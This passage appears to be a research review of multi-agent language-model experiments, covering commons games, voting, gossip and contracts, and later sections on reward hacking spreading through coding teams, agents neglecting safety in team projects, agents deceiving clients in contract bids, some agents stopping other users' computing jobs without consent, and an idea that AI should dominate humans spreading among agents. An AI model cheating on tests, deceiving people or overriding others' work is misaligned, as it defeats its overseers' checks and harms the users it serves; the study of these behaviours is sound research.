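The drift towards defection in Hindi has at least three possible explanations. Defectors may have earned more, GPT-4o may make strategies more selfish when it rewrites them in Hindi, or it may act less cooperatively when given a Hindi prompt with the same meaning. In most of the study's networks, cooperation and success were positively correlated. If this was also true among the agents of each generation in the Hindi populations, selection favoured cooperators there, and the drift must have come from something else, most likely rewriting. But the strength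 of the correlation varied by language, so this evidence isn't conclusive. Running each language with randomly chosen survivors would settle the question.

### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, had agents compete for contracts. Each agent knows its true costs and abilities, while the client knows only what the two bidders claim. In one scenario, a client has $5,000 and 14 days for a website. One bidder needs 21 days and the other needs $6,500, so neither can honestly promise to meet both the budget and the deadline. After a session, an agent learns whether it won, reflects on its performance and rewrites its own instructions.

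When the instructions didn't mention deception, the six models made at least one false claim in 84–94% of sessions before the rewriting and in 90–98% afterwards. The share of statements containing a falsehood rose by 12–20 percentage points, and the share of contracts won rose from 2–10% to 20–48%.

Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerges as an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rare alternatives can't displace. But their experiment couldn't test stability, because each agent rewrote its instructions only once and there was no population in which honest and deceptive agents could replace each other. The agents were also deceptive from the start, so the result looks more like an existing disposition getting stronger than a new one evolving.

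Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. The "before" results come from a test in which each bidder makes a single statement, so the share of sessions containing a falsehood should equal the share of statements containing a falsehood. For Alibaba's Qwen model, the paper reports 88% of sessions and 52% of statements. The two sides' win rates add up to only about 8% on average, although the client is instructed to pick one of them.

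The researchers also compared neutral, honest and deceptive guidance for the rewriting. The instructions in these tests already allowed deception, so the neutral condition was not fully neutral. With honest guidance, Google's Gemini still won every contract, though about 40% of its statements contained falsehoods. Deceptive strategies transferred better to nine new scenarios. Gemini and Qwen won all of them after deceptive guidance, while Qwen won 67% after honest guidance.

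Researchers could test whether the agents learned from winning and losing by telling them random results. If their bids became just as deceptive as they did with real results, the cause would be the model's habits in rewriting a sales pitch. If they didn't, the real feedback would matter.

### Are AI systems subject to natural selection?

These experiments bear on a debate that had been mostly theoretical. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) argued that AI systems will meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection and that competition will favour selfish systems. He expects that companies and governments will adopt whatever agents help them beat their rivals, and that those agents will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking.

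The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI systems can meet the conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs also vary, inherit traits and reproduce unequally, yet people have bred many of them to be obedient and rarely breed those that attack people. Boudry and Friederich argue that the outcome depends on whether selection is blind and who controls reproduction. People still decide which AI systems to build and release, so they regard these systems as domesticated. Market competition needn't change this. Airlines compete too, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers care about safety and governments regulate it.

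They caution that domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, since people can breed fighting dogs and armies can develop lethal AI. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that copied themselves and competed without human supervision would be very dangerous.

By Boudry and Friederich's criterion, the arithmetic market is a case of breeding, because the experimenters wrote the bankruptcy rules and a program controlled every replacement. The experiment is therefore not evidence that AI systems are escaping human control or acquiring a drive to dominate. But it shows that breeders can get a harmful trait they did not intend. Boudry and Friederich allow for such accidents, such as potato varieties that turned poisonous. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes a similar risk for chatbots. It argues that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive and flattering rather than domineering,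 and that flattery can reinforce users' unrealistic beliefs.

It is unclear how likely such accidents are outside the laboratory. The experiment used one model, one type of problem and a payment rule under which a wrong answer earned as much as a right one. After a pilot, Pilgrim and colleagues also adjusted the mutation prompt, the population size and the number of rounds. Customers who checked the answers would soon abandon a service that was right 10% of the time, so the danger is greater where checking is difficult or nobody bothers. The underlying model never changed, so an operator could also undo the damage by restoring the original prompt, if somebody noticed it.

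A central issue in a later exchange is what human selectors can notice. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. (Luc Steels introduced the naming game.) Their *Reply to Boudry* argues that breeding can go wrong too, because people can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, and behavioural tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* (2026) grants this risk but points out that people bred dogs for millennia without understanding genetics.

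The two sides also disagree about evidence of deception. Boudry's essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), written before the *Reply to Boudry* appeared, argues that a Darwinian account of deception would require deceptive agents to outcompete honest ones over many generations and pass the trait on. The bidding experiment doesn't meet this standard because it involved only a single rewriting. Boudry adds that developers usually retrain models that deceive, so deception currently makes a model less likely to be copied. The *Reply to Boudry*, by Müller and colleagues, warns that deception could give AI systems leverage over people whether it evolved or came from training, and that such systems could eventually become able to replicate and pass on changes.

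Müller and colleagues objected earlier that control over copying isn't centralised, since many users and companies modify openly available models for their own purposes. Boudry answers that these users and companies are still breeders, however many there are, and that their different tastes make it less likely that all AI systems will evolve in the same direction. The point about tastes is less convincing when the breeders share a cost. Almost everyone who runs a language model pays for tokens or limits their use, so people with different aims may all favour prompts that save tokens, and lose some accuracy as a result.

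## Cooperation under voting, gossip and sanctions

The agents in the arithmetic market never communicated, so they could not object to what was spreading. In other experiments, agents can propose a rule, argue about it, vote on it and punish whoever breaks it. The norm is then both a written rule and a pattern of behaviour, and the two can differ, since a group may vote to limit its catch and still overfish. Researchers can also put different models under the same institution (the same rules for making and enforcing decisions), which helps to show where cooperation comes from.

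### How a shared lake collapses

Many of these experiments use a shared resource that renews itself. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately choose how much to catch, then see what everybody caught and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fish population collapses. A run lasts at most 12 months.

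The agents can each catch 10 tons a month indefinitely, because the 50 tons they leave double to 100. If each takes 11 tons instead, the lake holds 90 tons at the start of the second month, 70 at the start of the third and 30 at the start of the fourth, when it runs out. Each extra ton caught now leaves the group two fewer tons next month, but only a fifth of that loss falls on the agent that caught it. Holding back gives each agent 120 tons over the year, compared with 20 if the group empties the lake at once. Two other versions, with sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic.

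GPT-4o did best of the 15 models in the 2024 study, preserving the resource in 53.3% of runs. Claude 3 Opus preserved it in 46.7% and GPT-4 Turbo in 40%, while most models never did. Conversation helped the more successful models, which overused the resource by 22% without it. Adding a sentence to each agent's memory stating how much everyone could take before the resource would shrink increased the average survival time by four months.

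When Piatti and colleagues asked models individually how much to harvest, they chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. The groups that saved the lake therefore did something their members mostly don't do alone, so the result fails the narrow test of anchoring. It does better on the wide test, because a model's score on this solo question explained 92% of the variation in how long its groups survived. However, most models' groups collapsed within the first two months, so this fit depends on a few successful models.

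The researchers also added a selfish newcomer to groups of four GPT-4o agents that had already fished together for three months. In one run, the others persuaded the newcomer to catch less. Overall survival fell from 53.3% (eight of 15 runs) to 33.3% (five of 15), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The agents could enforce norms only by talking, and the researchers never removed communication after a norm had formed, so the study doesn't show whether a norm would have lasted without it.

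*[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues, 2025) largely reproduced these results and also tested models trained to reason, including DeepSeek-R1. The reasoning models did better than general-purpose models of similar size, and newer models relied less on explicit limits. *Reproducibility Study* (Silverio, Chezan and colleagues, 2026) found that explicit numbers helped agents more than abstract ethical prompts. Both results suggest that many of the early failures came from poor foresight rather than greed.

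Reasoning had the opposite effect in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), where agents contribute to a common fund. Each round, they choose between a group whose members can pay to punish one another and a group without punishment. Llama 3.3 70B contributed at a rate of about 90%, compared with about 40% for OpenAI's o1 and o3 reasoning models. The results probably differ because even a selfish agent wants the lake to survive, whereas a selfish contributor to a common fund is better off keeping its money. Reasoning may make models better at finding the most profitable choice.

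In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four agents with equal power kept a shared pool of money near its maximum, but the pool collapsed earlier and more often when some agents had more power than others.

### Proposing, voting and punishing

GovSim agents can talk, but they have no formal way to adopt a rule. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, added one. Each round of their fishing game has four steps:

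1. **Fishing:** each agent chooses an effort between 0 and 1. Its catch depends on its effort and on how many fish are left. It must then eat a fixed amount, and it dies if its savings run out.
2. **Punishment:** each agent may name another agent, which loses part of its savings.
3. **Learning:** each agent sees the others' efforts and savings, rewrites its own strategy and proposes a policy for the community.
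4. **Voting:** the agents vote, and the exact wording of the winning policy goes into everybody's next prompt.

The agents don't know how effort translates into long-term survival, so they have to work it out from what happens. In a version with simple rule-based agents, a formula makes agents copy richer ones. The language-model agents only see who is richer and can draw their own conclusions. The prompt also includes a cost for punishing, but the paper's default settings set it to zero. If that default applied to the language-model agents, they did not have the incentive to leave punishment to others that weakens image scoring in the donor game.

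The default lake holds up to 300 fish, and the stock grows fastest when the lake is half full. It then gains 15 fish per round in the "harsh" setting and 45 in the "rich" one, or 1.5 and 4.5 for each of ten agents. Agents begin with either an altruistic motto, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", or a selfish one. A run ends when the fish stock collapses, an agent starves or 50 rounds are complete.

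In the harsh setting, the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) lasted longer when they started with altruistic mottos, but smaller models collapsed early whatever their motto. In the rich setting, DeepSeek-R1 often reached round 50, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o typically lasted about 30 rounds. Smaller models often did better with selfish mottos there, because altruistic agents sometimes caught too little and starved.

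| Share of the variation in survival time explained by | Harsh lake | Rich lake |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 6% | 28% |
| The mix of starting mottos | 2% | 2% |
| The particular combination of the two | 11% | 4% |

All the models had the same institution, but they still differed in the rich setting. In the harsh setting, neither the model nor the mottos explained much.

The groups' policies suggest that DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o differed more in how fast they learned than in their values. In the examples Gupta and colleagues print from the rich setting, both groups started by recommending maximum effort. The DeepSeek-R1 group had cut its target to 0.6 by round 10, and later added penalties and a common fund for villagers at risk of starving. The GPT-4o group's target fell more slowly, to 0.9, then 0.8, and reached 0.6 only by round 30, although the paper describes GPT-4o's targets as essentially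 unchanged.

Gupta and colleagues also removed parts of the loop for three models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. Groups lasted 16 rounds on average with neither voting nor a view of others' success, 18 with only the view of others and 27 with only voting. The reported averages imply about 23 rounds for the full system, so seeing others' success seems to have hurt groups that could vote. A likely reason is that the richest agent at any moment is often one that overfishes. Voting didn't help every model. With voting alone, GPT-4o groups lasted 17 rounds, about the three-model average without either mechanism, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B groups lasted 32.

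When the researchers switched off punishment at round 15 for the rule-based agents, cooperation soon declined. They didn't run this test on language-model agents, so it is unknown whether those agents' norms depended on punishment.

Discussion may change agents' behaviour more than the threat of exclusion does. In the common-fund experiment by Muralidharan and colleagues, agents rated one another, and the ratings influenced who got to play with whom. Agents that gave less than their groupmates received worse ratings but hardly changed their behaviour. They corrected themselves much more when the group could also discuss contributions. By the last rounds, members of these groups agreed closely on what people typically gave, but less closely on what was acceptable. After the researchers disrupted the groups with adversarial agents, expectations recovered faster than behaviour. The disruption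 did not test whether a norm persists after discussion ends.

### Laws that agents write as code

In Gupta and colleagues' game, agents can vote for a policy and then ignore it. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, prevented this by having agents write laws as short computer programs. A checker tests each proposal and previews its effects before the five agents vote. If a law passes, software applies it every round. A law can limit catches, move savings between agents or expel an agent.

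When fish were plentiful, 21 of 40 runs (52.5%) without laws lasted 12 rounds with no agent starving, compared with 30 of 40 (75%) with laws. The difference is not significant after correcting for the number of tests. In the hardest setting, the lake shrinks until it yields only 28 fish per round. Each agent needs seven, so that is enough for four agents but not for five unless they have savings. In this setting, laws raised the share of runs without starvation only from 0% to 2.5%.

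The agents proposed laws to expel members, but across all settings only 1.6% of these laws passed when the preview named an agent who would be expelled. In the hardest setting, most of these laws would have expelled at least two agents, often including the one that proposed the law.

To test what drove the votes, Rehm took one expulsion law from a run and varied when it took effect. The law received 8% of votes when the expulsion was immediate and the preview named the victim, but 55% when the expulsion came later and the preview named no one. A gap remained even when voters saw the full code, and most of them mentioned the expulsion in their reasons. In a separate test under severe scarcity, agents voted for their own expulsion 91% of the time after a sentence about duty to the community and 2.5% of the time after one about self-interest.

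Rehm could measure these responses one ballot at a time, so they fit the wide sense of anchoring. But a forecast based on one wording of the ballot could be badly wrong for another. Compliance with these laws isn't evidence that agents are disposed to cooperate, because the software gives them no choice. Rehm didn't test whether agents would keep to a catch limit after it was repealed.

### Gossip as enforcement

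Groups can also enforce a norm without votes or fines if their members remember who behaved badly. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested this with a version of the donor game in which only the donor and the recipient see what the donor does. When gossip is allowed, the recipient then sends everyone a message about the donor's action, in one of five tones ranging from praise to criticism. The prompts tell all agents to pursue their own long-term interest.

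As with image scoring, giving pays only if the gift that a bad reputation would forfeit, *b*, is worth more than the cost of giving, *c*. Here that gift comes a round later. If an agent values a unit in the next round at γ units now, and gossip reliably exposes those who refuse, the condition is

γ*b* > *c*.

It also requires a game without a known end. If everybody knows which round is the last, players have no selfish reason to give during that round, so they have no reason to protect their reputations in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

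| Model | Gifts without gossip | Gifts with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

The last three results varied widely across each model's five runs. The runs were also short. Zhu and colleagues score each agent by its gifts minus its refusals, and agents that never gave scored exactly −4, so each agent decided only four times.

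Six of the eight models never gave without gossip, so their cooperation depended on it. If the agents knew when the game would end, the models that the paper classes as reasoning models mostly refused to give even with gossip, as the theory predicts. Some chat models still gave. With no known end, the same DeepSeek model gave almost as often in chat mode as in reasoning mode, so reasoning wasn't necessary for building reputations.

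The wording of the gossip mattered as well as the information in it. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless they also told the agents which number was good. Even then, several models cooperated less than they did with full messages. Most models also coped with two colluding agents that gave nothing, praised each other and slandered the rest. But Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, found that badly disposed agents file false reports to get rid of competitors, so whether peer reports are a sound basis for sanctions depends on who files them.

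Zhu and colleagues compared separate runs with and without gossip but never removed gossip partway through a run. If they had, the agents might have kept giving for a while because they would still have had the old messages, but any that started defecting after the removal would have kept their good reputations.

### Contracts, mediators and the starting disposition

*CoopEval* compares several institutions using the same six model set-ups and four social dilemmas. In its prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

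A contract can change these payoffs. For example, if a player who defects against a cooperator must give the other player 2 points, each player gets 2 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting, whatever the other does. A mediator instead plays on behalf of anyone who delegates the decision to it. It might cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does, so delegating carries no risk of exploitation. The models propose the contracts and mediators themselves and choose one by vote.

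The table shows average payoffs on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The last column shows payoffs after simulated selection among the models.

| Institution | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with the partner's past actions | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' histories too | 0.23 | not calculated |
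| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection worsened outcomes without an institution and improved them with one. It did not inherently favour selfish models, because the institution determined which behaviour was rewarded.

Reputation worked much less well in *CoopEval* than gossip did for Zhu and colleagues. Their tables cover groups running on a single model, whereas *CoopEval* mixes models, and a few defectors can make the other agents wary. Agents in *CoopEval* also saw only records of past actions, without anyone's judgement of them. Neither study varied these features separately, so it is unclear which matters more.

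Without an institution, the recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, almost always defected. GPT-4o, released in 2024, cooperated about half the time, except in the common-fund game. The prompts told every model to maximise its own points, which in a game played once means defecting, so the newer models may just be better at following the instruction. GPT-4o sometimes worked out the best move and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable", so some of its cooperation was a mistake. The difference is therefore not clear evidence that newer training has made models less cooperative, and in Affonso's games Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in most of its decisions.

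Under these instructions, cooperation came mainly from the institution, and the reasons that models gave for cooperating were mostly about their own payoffs. But an institution only helps models that can use it. With mediators, the average payoff was above 0.85 for Claude and Gemini but only 0.24 for GPT-4o, which often failed to delegate even when delegating was the best move. The study didn't remove a contract or mediator after agents had got used to it, but given the reasons they gave, they would probably have gone back to defecting.

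### When the good examples disappear

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, came closest to testing whether cooperation continues after its support is removed. Groups of ten players contributed to a common fund for ten rounds, and some groups included one or two simple programs that always gave everything. The other players ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. Without the generous programs, contributions tended to fall from round to round. With one program they stayed roughly level, and with two they rose.

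Each agent then played a single round with nine strangers, without any generous programs or record of past contributions. Agents that had previously played alongside generous programs did not give significantly more or less than those that had not. Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents had complied with the norm without internalising it.

The test was severe, however, because it removed the examples, the familiar partners and the prospect of future rounds all at once. A selfish agent has good reason to give less to strangers it will never meet again. The agents also kept only a short summary of their beliefs from the earlier rounds. The generous programs had set an example but never punished anybody, so the result is little evidence about sanctions. A better test would keep the partners, the memories and the repeated game, and remove only the punishment, gossip or contract once the norm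 had formed.

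## How cheating and neglect spread in teams of working agents

In most of the games described so far, it isn't obvious how developers would want an agent to behave. For example, an agent that keeps its units in the donor game breaks no rule. Developers' wishes are clearer when agents are doing a job, because developers train models to follow instructions and to act on dangers they notice. Three studies from October and November 2026 gave agents such work and examined how their behavior changed around other agents.

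### A forbidden way to pass a test

*Reward hacking* means earning a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tests whether it spreads from agent to agent. Vaid ran 17 experiments and wrote down the design, sample size and predictions for each in advance.

Every agent received a programming problem and some tests for checking its program. One test had the wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade working around the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could hand in a correct program that failed the faulty test, or report the fault. An agent cheated if it worked around the faulty test to make it pass. Software flagged suspicious programs. Language models then checked all the flagged programs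 and a random tenth of the rest, without knowing what each agent had seen.

The study covers 20,111 agents and six commercial models, but about four-fifths of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6-luna. The total counts an agent once for each round it worked.

### What one accepted cheat does

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then formed teams of 4 and 16 that worked for three rounds. Each agent could open a record of the programs its teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled a program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise, so it labelled successful cheats "accepted" and correct programs "rejected".

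In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated. Later, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These two figures probably overstate the influence of teammates. Some problems may be more tempting than others, which would make an agent working on them more likely both to see a teammate's cheat and to cheat itself.

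To avoid this difficulty, Vaid also planted records. In several experiments, agents saw the program of a real cheater from the live teams, and Vaid changed one feature of the record at a time. Each version usually went to 84 agents, six for each of 14 problems. The table shows how often three of the models cheated when Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats.

| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6-terra |
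|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

For GPT-5.6-luna, one accepted cheat raised the rate from 44% to 96%, a smaller increase than in the live teams, where it rose from 4% to 94%.

Much of the 44% came from one sentence in the instructions, which stated that programs passing the visible tests are accepted. With an empty record, and so no example from a teammate, single agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents that didn't read it cheated in 4 of 68.

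Claude Opus 5.5 behaved quite differently. With an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

### Rejections and warnings

In Bicchieri's terms, an accepted cheat could create both kinds of expectation, that others break the rule and that whoever runs the system doesn't mind. Vaid separated the two by changing the label on the same cheat. A line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the programs and approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat (34%) also cheated. The main text gives no rate for agents that worked under the same reviewer without seeing a cheat, so it is unclear how much of the 34% resulted from seeing the cheat.

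Agents may copy rejected cheats because they can learn a method from the record as well as a norm. The cheat passes the faulty test, which no correct program can do. The quality of the example also mattered. Agents copied cheats in 48 of 84 cases when other agents had written them, but in only 11 of 84 when the experimenters had.

Warnings worked best when the cheat had not yet been marked as accepted. After an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled, but 82% did if the record showed it as accepted. When agents could see an unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. A message from the cheater recommending its own approach made no difference.

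### How far the habit travels

Vaid next built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest programs of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were always honest. The share of cheats among the unplanted agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the planted honest agents kept silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Only the first cheater was planted, so this last comparison has the same weakness as the one in the live teams.

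The problem is worse outside the laboratory, where agents partly choose what they read. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case in which bad conduct seems to have spread among a large group of agents through a message board. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may have encouraged agents that were already close to cheating.

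Whether agents carry the habit of cheating over to new work depends on what they remember. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record for one problem, 70% cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. But these agents still had the first problem in their conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) also suggests that memory matters. In series of ten word games, agents that remembered earlier games almost always cheated again once they had cheated.

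### Leaving safety to somebody else

Teams can also fail because nobody steps in. In the 1960s, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané studied how people become less likely to help in an emergency if they think others could, which they called *diffusion of responsibility*. Srinivasan and colleagues examined whether agents show a similar effect, failing in a team to prevent a harm they would prevent on their own.

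In their main task, agents write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment costs $4,000, discharge costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The agents must try to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but they can't do both. Among the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis, and the budget pays for treating 14. A program that keeps to the budget therefore misses at least half of the cases, while one that catches 27, the number needed to reach 95%, costs at least $1,445 per patient.

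Either a single agent wrote the whole program, or a project manager divided the work among eight coders who couldn't message one another. Averaged over five Claude models, the teams' programs caught a smaller share of cases than the single agents' programs, by about 24 percentage points. The gap was 1 point for Sonnet 4.6 and 59 points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five. In a second task, building a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So a model's result on one task didn't predict its result on the other.

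To find out how much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, the researchers had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it was missing patients and tried to fix it. When they controlled for these three behaviours, the sepsis gap shrank from 24 points to 4, so the behaviours accounted for 84% of it. For the recommender they accounted for only 16%, which was not statistically significant.

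The researchers assigned agents to teams but didn't assign who tested or fixed anything, so they caution that the 84% isn't a causal estimate. The model that read the transcripts was also given each run's final score beforehand. It had to support every judgement with a quotation, but the score could still have influenced what it looked for.

### Why a safety lead worked better than a chat

The table shows how many percentage points each change added to a team's safety score. For comparison, the first row shows how much higher a single agent scored than the unchanged team.

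| Change | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The effect of group chat in the sepsis task varied widely between models. Chat raised the score by 54 points for Mythos Preview, did nothing for Sonnet 4.6 and lowered it by 3 points for Opus 4.6. It lets coders raise a concern, but it doesn't make anybody responsible for acting on it. Peer review wasn't reliable either, even when the prompt told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Reviewers still approved or rejected one coder's part at a time. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system also failed to close the gap, which would make sense if coders left the shared responsibility to one another.

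One of the eight coders was the safety lead, who was responsible for making the complete program safe and could change anyone's files. Teams with a lead tested the program and fixed faults about as a single agent would. The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, hardly changed how often agents tested. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document made each coder more cautious in its own part of the program.

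The lead alone closed the sepsis gap but did almost nothing for the recommender gap, and the document alone helped only modestly. Using both was the most reliable, though it closed only about two-thirds of the recommender gap. In a third task, writing proposals for consulting clients, an independent ethics lead raised the ethics scores of teams of Opus 4.1 agents above that of a single agent.

### One agent each, or one for everybody

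The coders in these teams shared a goal, but *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that serve different people who need the same resource. It compares one coordinator agent that acts for every user with teams in which each user has their own agent, using five models and 77 scenarios in four settings.

In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result. Teams achieved 30% if the agents could message one another and 7% if they couldn't.

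Larger teams had more idle members. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four (about 2.6 agents per team) to 10% in teams of 16 (about 1.6). For GPT-5.6-sol, the share fell from 82% (about 3.3 agents) to 25% (about 4). This resembles diffusion of responsibility, although the small and large teams also had different jobs. Adding a lead that knew to put the most valuable jobs first made teams of four and eight do better than the coordinator.

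Other remedies worked better in other settings. When personal assistants placed a group order, a lead made hardly any difference, because the agent placing the order often hadn't yet received the message about what a user wanted. When the researchers repeated failed Opus 5 runs, 46% succeeded with no changes, and 73% succeeded when the software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. At a simulated clinic, agents often had the facts about an urgent patient but still didn't book a same-day appointment. Explicit instructions to do so, and to act on information from other callers, raised the Opus 5 teams' score from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% with the coordinator.

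These gaps are weaker evidence of misconduct than Vaid's results, because the coordinator knows what everybody wants, while a team member knows mainly what its own user wants. An agent that serves its user faithfully can still leave the group worse off. Some conduct is harder to excuse. In the computing setting, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

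### Drift, or a disposition to copy?

By the narrow test, the cheating teams drifted. The model rarely cheated when working alone but cheated nearly every time in a team, even though its weights and the rule in its instructions were the same. Its behavior also moved away from what its developers intended, so on this reading, the group undid part of the training.

But training also determines how readily an agent copies what it sees. In Vaid's planted-record experiments, a single agent with no live team read a file and responded to it, which is the kind of measurement the wide test calls for. Neglect can also be read as a product of training. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that sticking to an assigned task is often sensible, since an agent that exceeds its instructions can also do harm. A norm of cheating or neglect may therefore stem from a model's dispositions and still be the opposite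 of what developers wanted.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that the model matters. The researchers bred ideas for their ability to spread through teams of coding agents. Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, generally spread better than harmful ones. The idea that AI should dominate humans took hold among Gemini 3 Flash agents but not among Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 agents. A short warning in the prompt stopped nearly all spread.

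A model's disposition is hard to guess without measuring it. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models choose suppliers under an environmental regulation. Compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%, and developers' descriptions of their training didn't predict which models would comply. Among other things, news that another agent had escaped a fine led models to break the rule.

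An experiment could separate the two readings by making a forecast before any team exists. Researchers would first measure how often single agents cheat after reading records with different numbers of cheats. Take the figures for GPT-5.6-luna and a team of four. In the first round, 44% cheat. An agent's three teammates are all honest with a probability of 0.56³, or about 18%, so the forecast for the second round is

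0.18 × 44% + 0.82 × 96% ≈ 87%.

The forecast for the third round is about 96%, assuming that all problems are equally tempting and that three cheats are no more persuasive than one. Researchers would then run live teams. If cheating settled near the forecast, the norm would be anchored in the wide sense. A lasting difference would suggest that something in the live exchange affects cheating, such as the excuses agents give one another.

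Researchers could also test this by training a version of the model not to copy cheats, without changing how often it cheats alone. If cheating no longer spread, that would be good evidence that the disposition to copy had caused the spread. To study neglect, they could give a lone agent one part of a project and an invented account of its colleagues, then see whether it fixed a fault in somebody else's part.

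### Cheating passed to new agents

None of the three studies followed a habit across several generations. Vaid's handover of notes covers a single replacement, after which most of the effect had gone. The closest work is *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026). They trained small models in a way that led them to cheat, then passed the programs these models wrote to a chain of six agents that had no such training. Each agent saw only programs that the previous agent had written for other problems and that had passed a flawed check. The check acts as selection because programs that fail it are not passed on.

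Whether cheating grows along such a chain depends on two measurable responses. Suppose each agent reads *k* programs, of which a small fraction *x* are cheats. It then sees a cheat with a probability of about *kx*. Let θ be the probability that it cheats after seeing one, and *u* the probability that it passes the check without cheating when it has seen none. Among its own passing programs, the fraction of cheats is then about

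*x* × *k*θ/*u*.

Rare cheats become more common if *k*θ/*u* is greater than 1 and die out if it is less. With *k* = 5 and θ = 0.1, this ratio is about 0.6 on easy problems where *u* is 0.8, and 2 on hard ones where *u* is 0.25. Hard problems favour cheating because fewer honest programs survive, so cheats make up a larger share of those that do.

The chains behaved much as predicted. When they used the full set of problems, honest programs generally diluted the cheating ones, but on hard problems cheating persisted in several chains and increased in some that ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Hu and colleagues also calculated that the increase should stop if honest programs supplied from outside made up about 53% of the candidates. Cheating grew when no honest programs were supplied, persisted when they made up 36% of the candidates, and declined at 53% and 69%.

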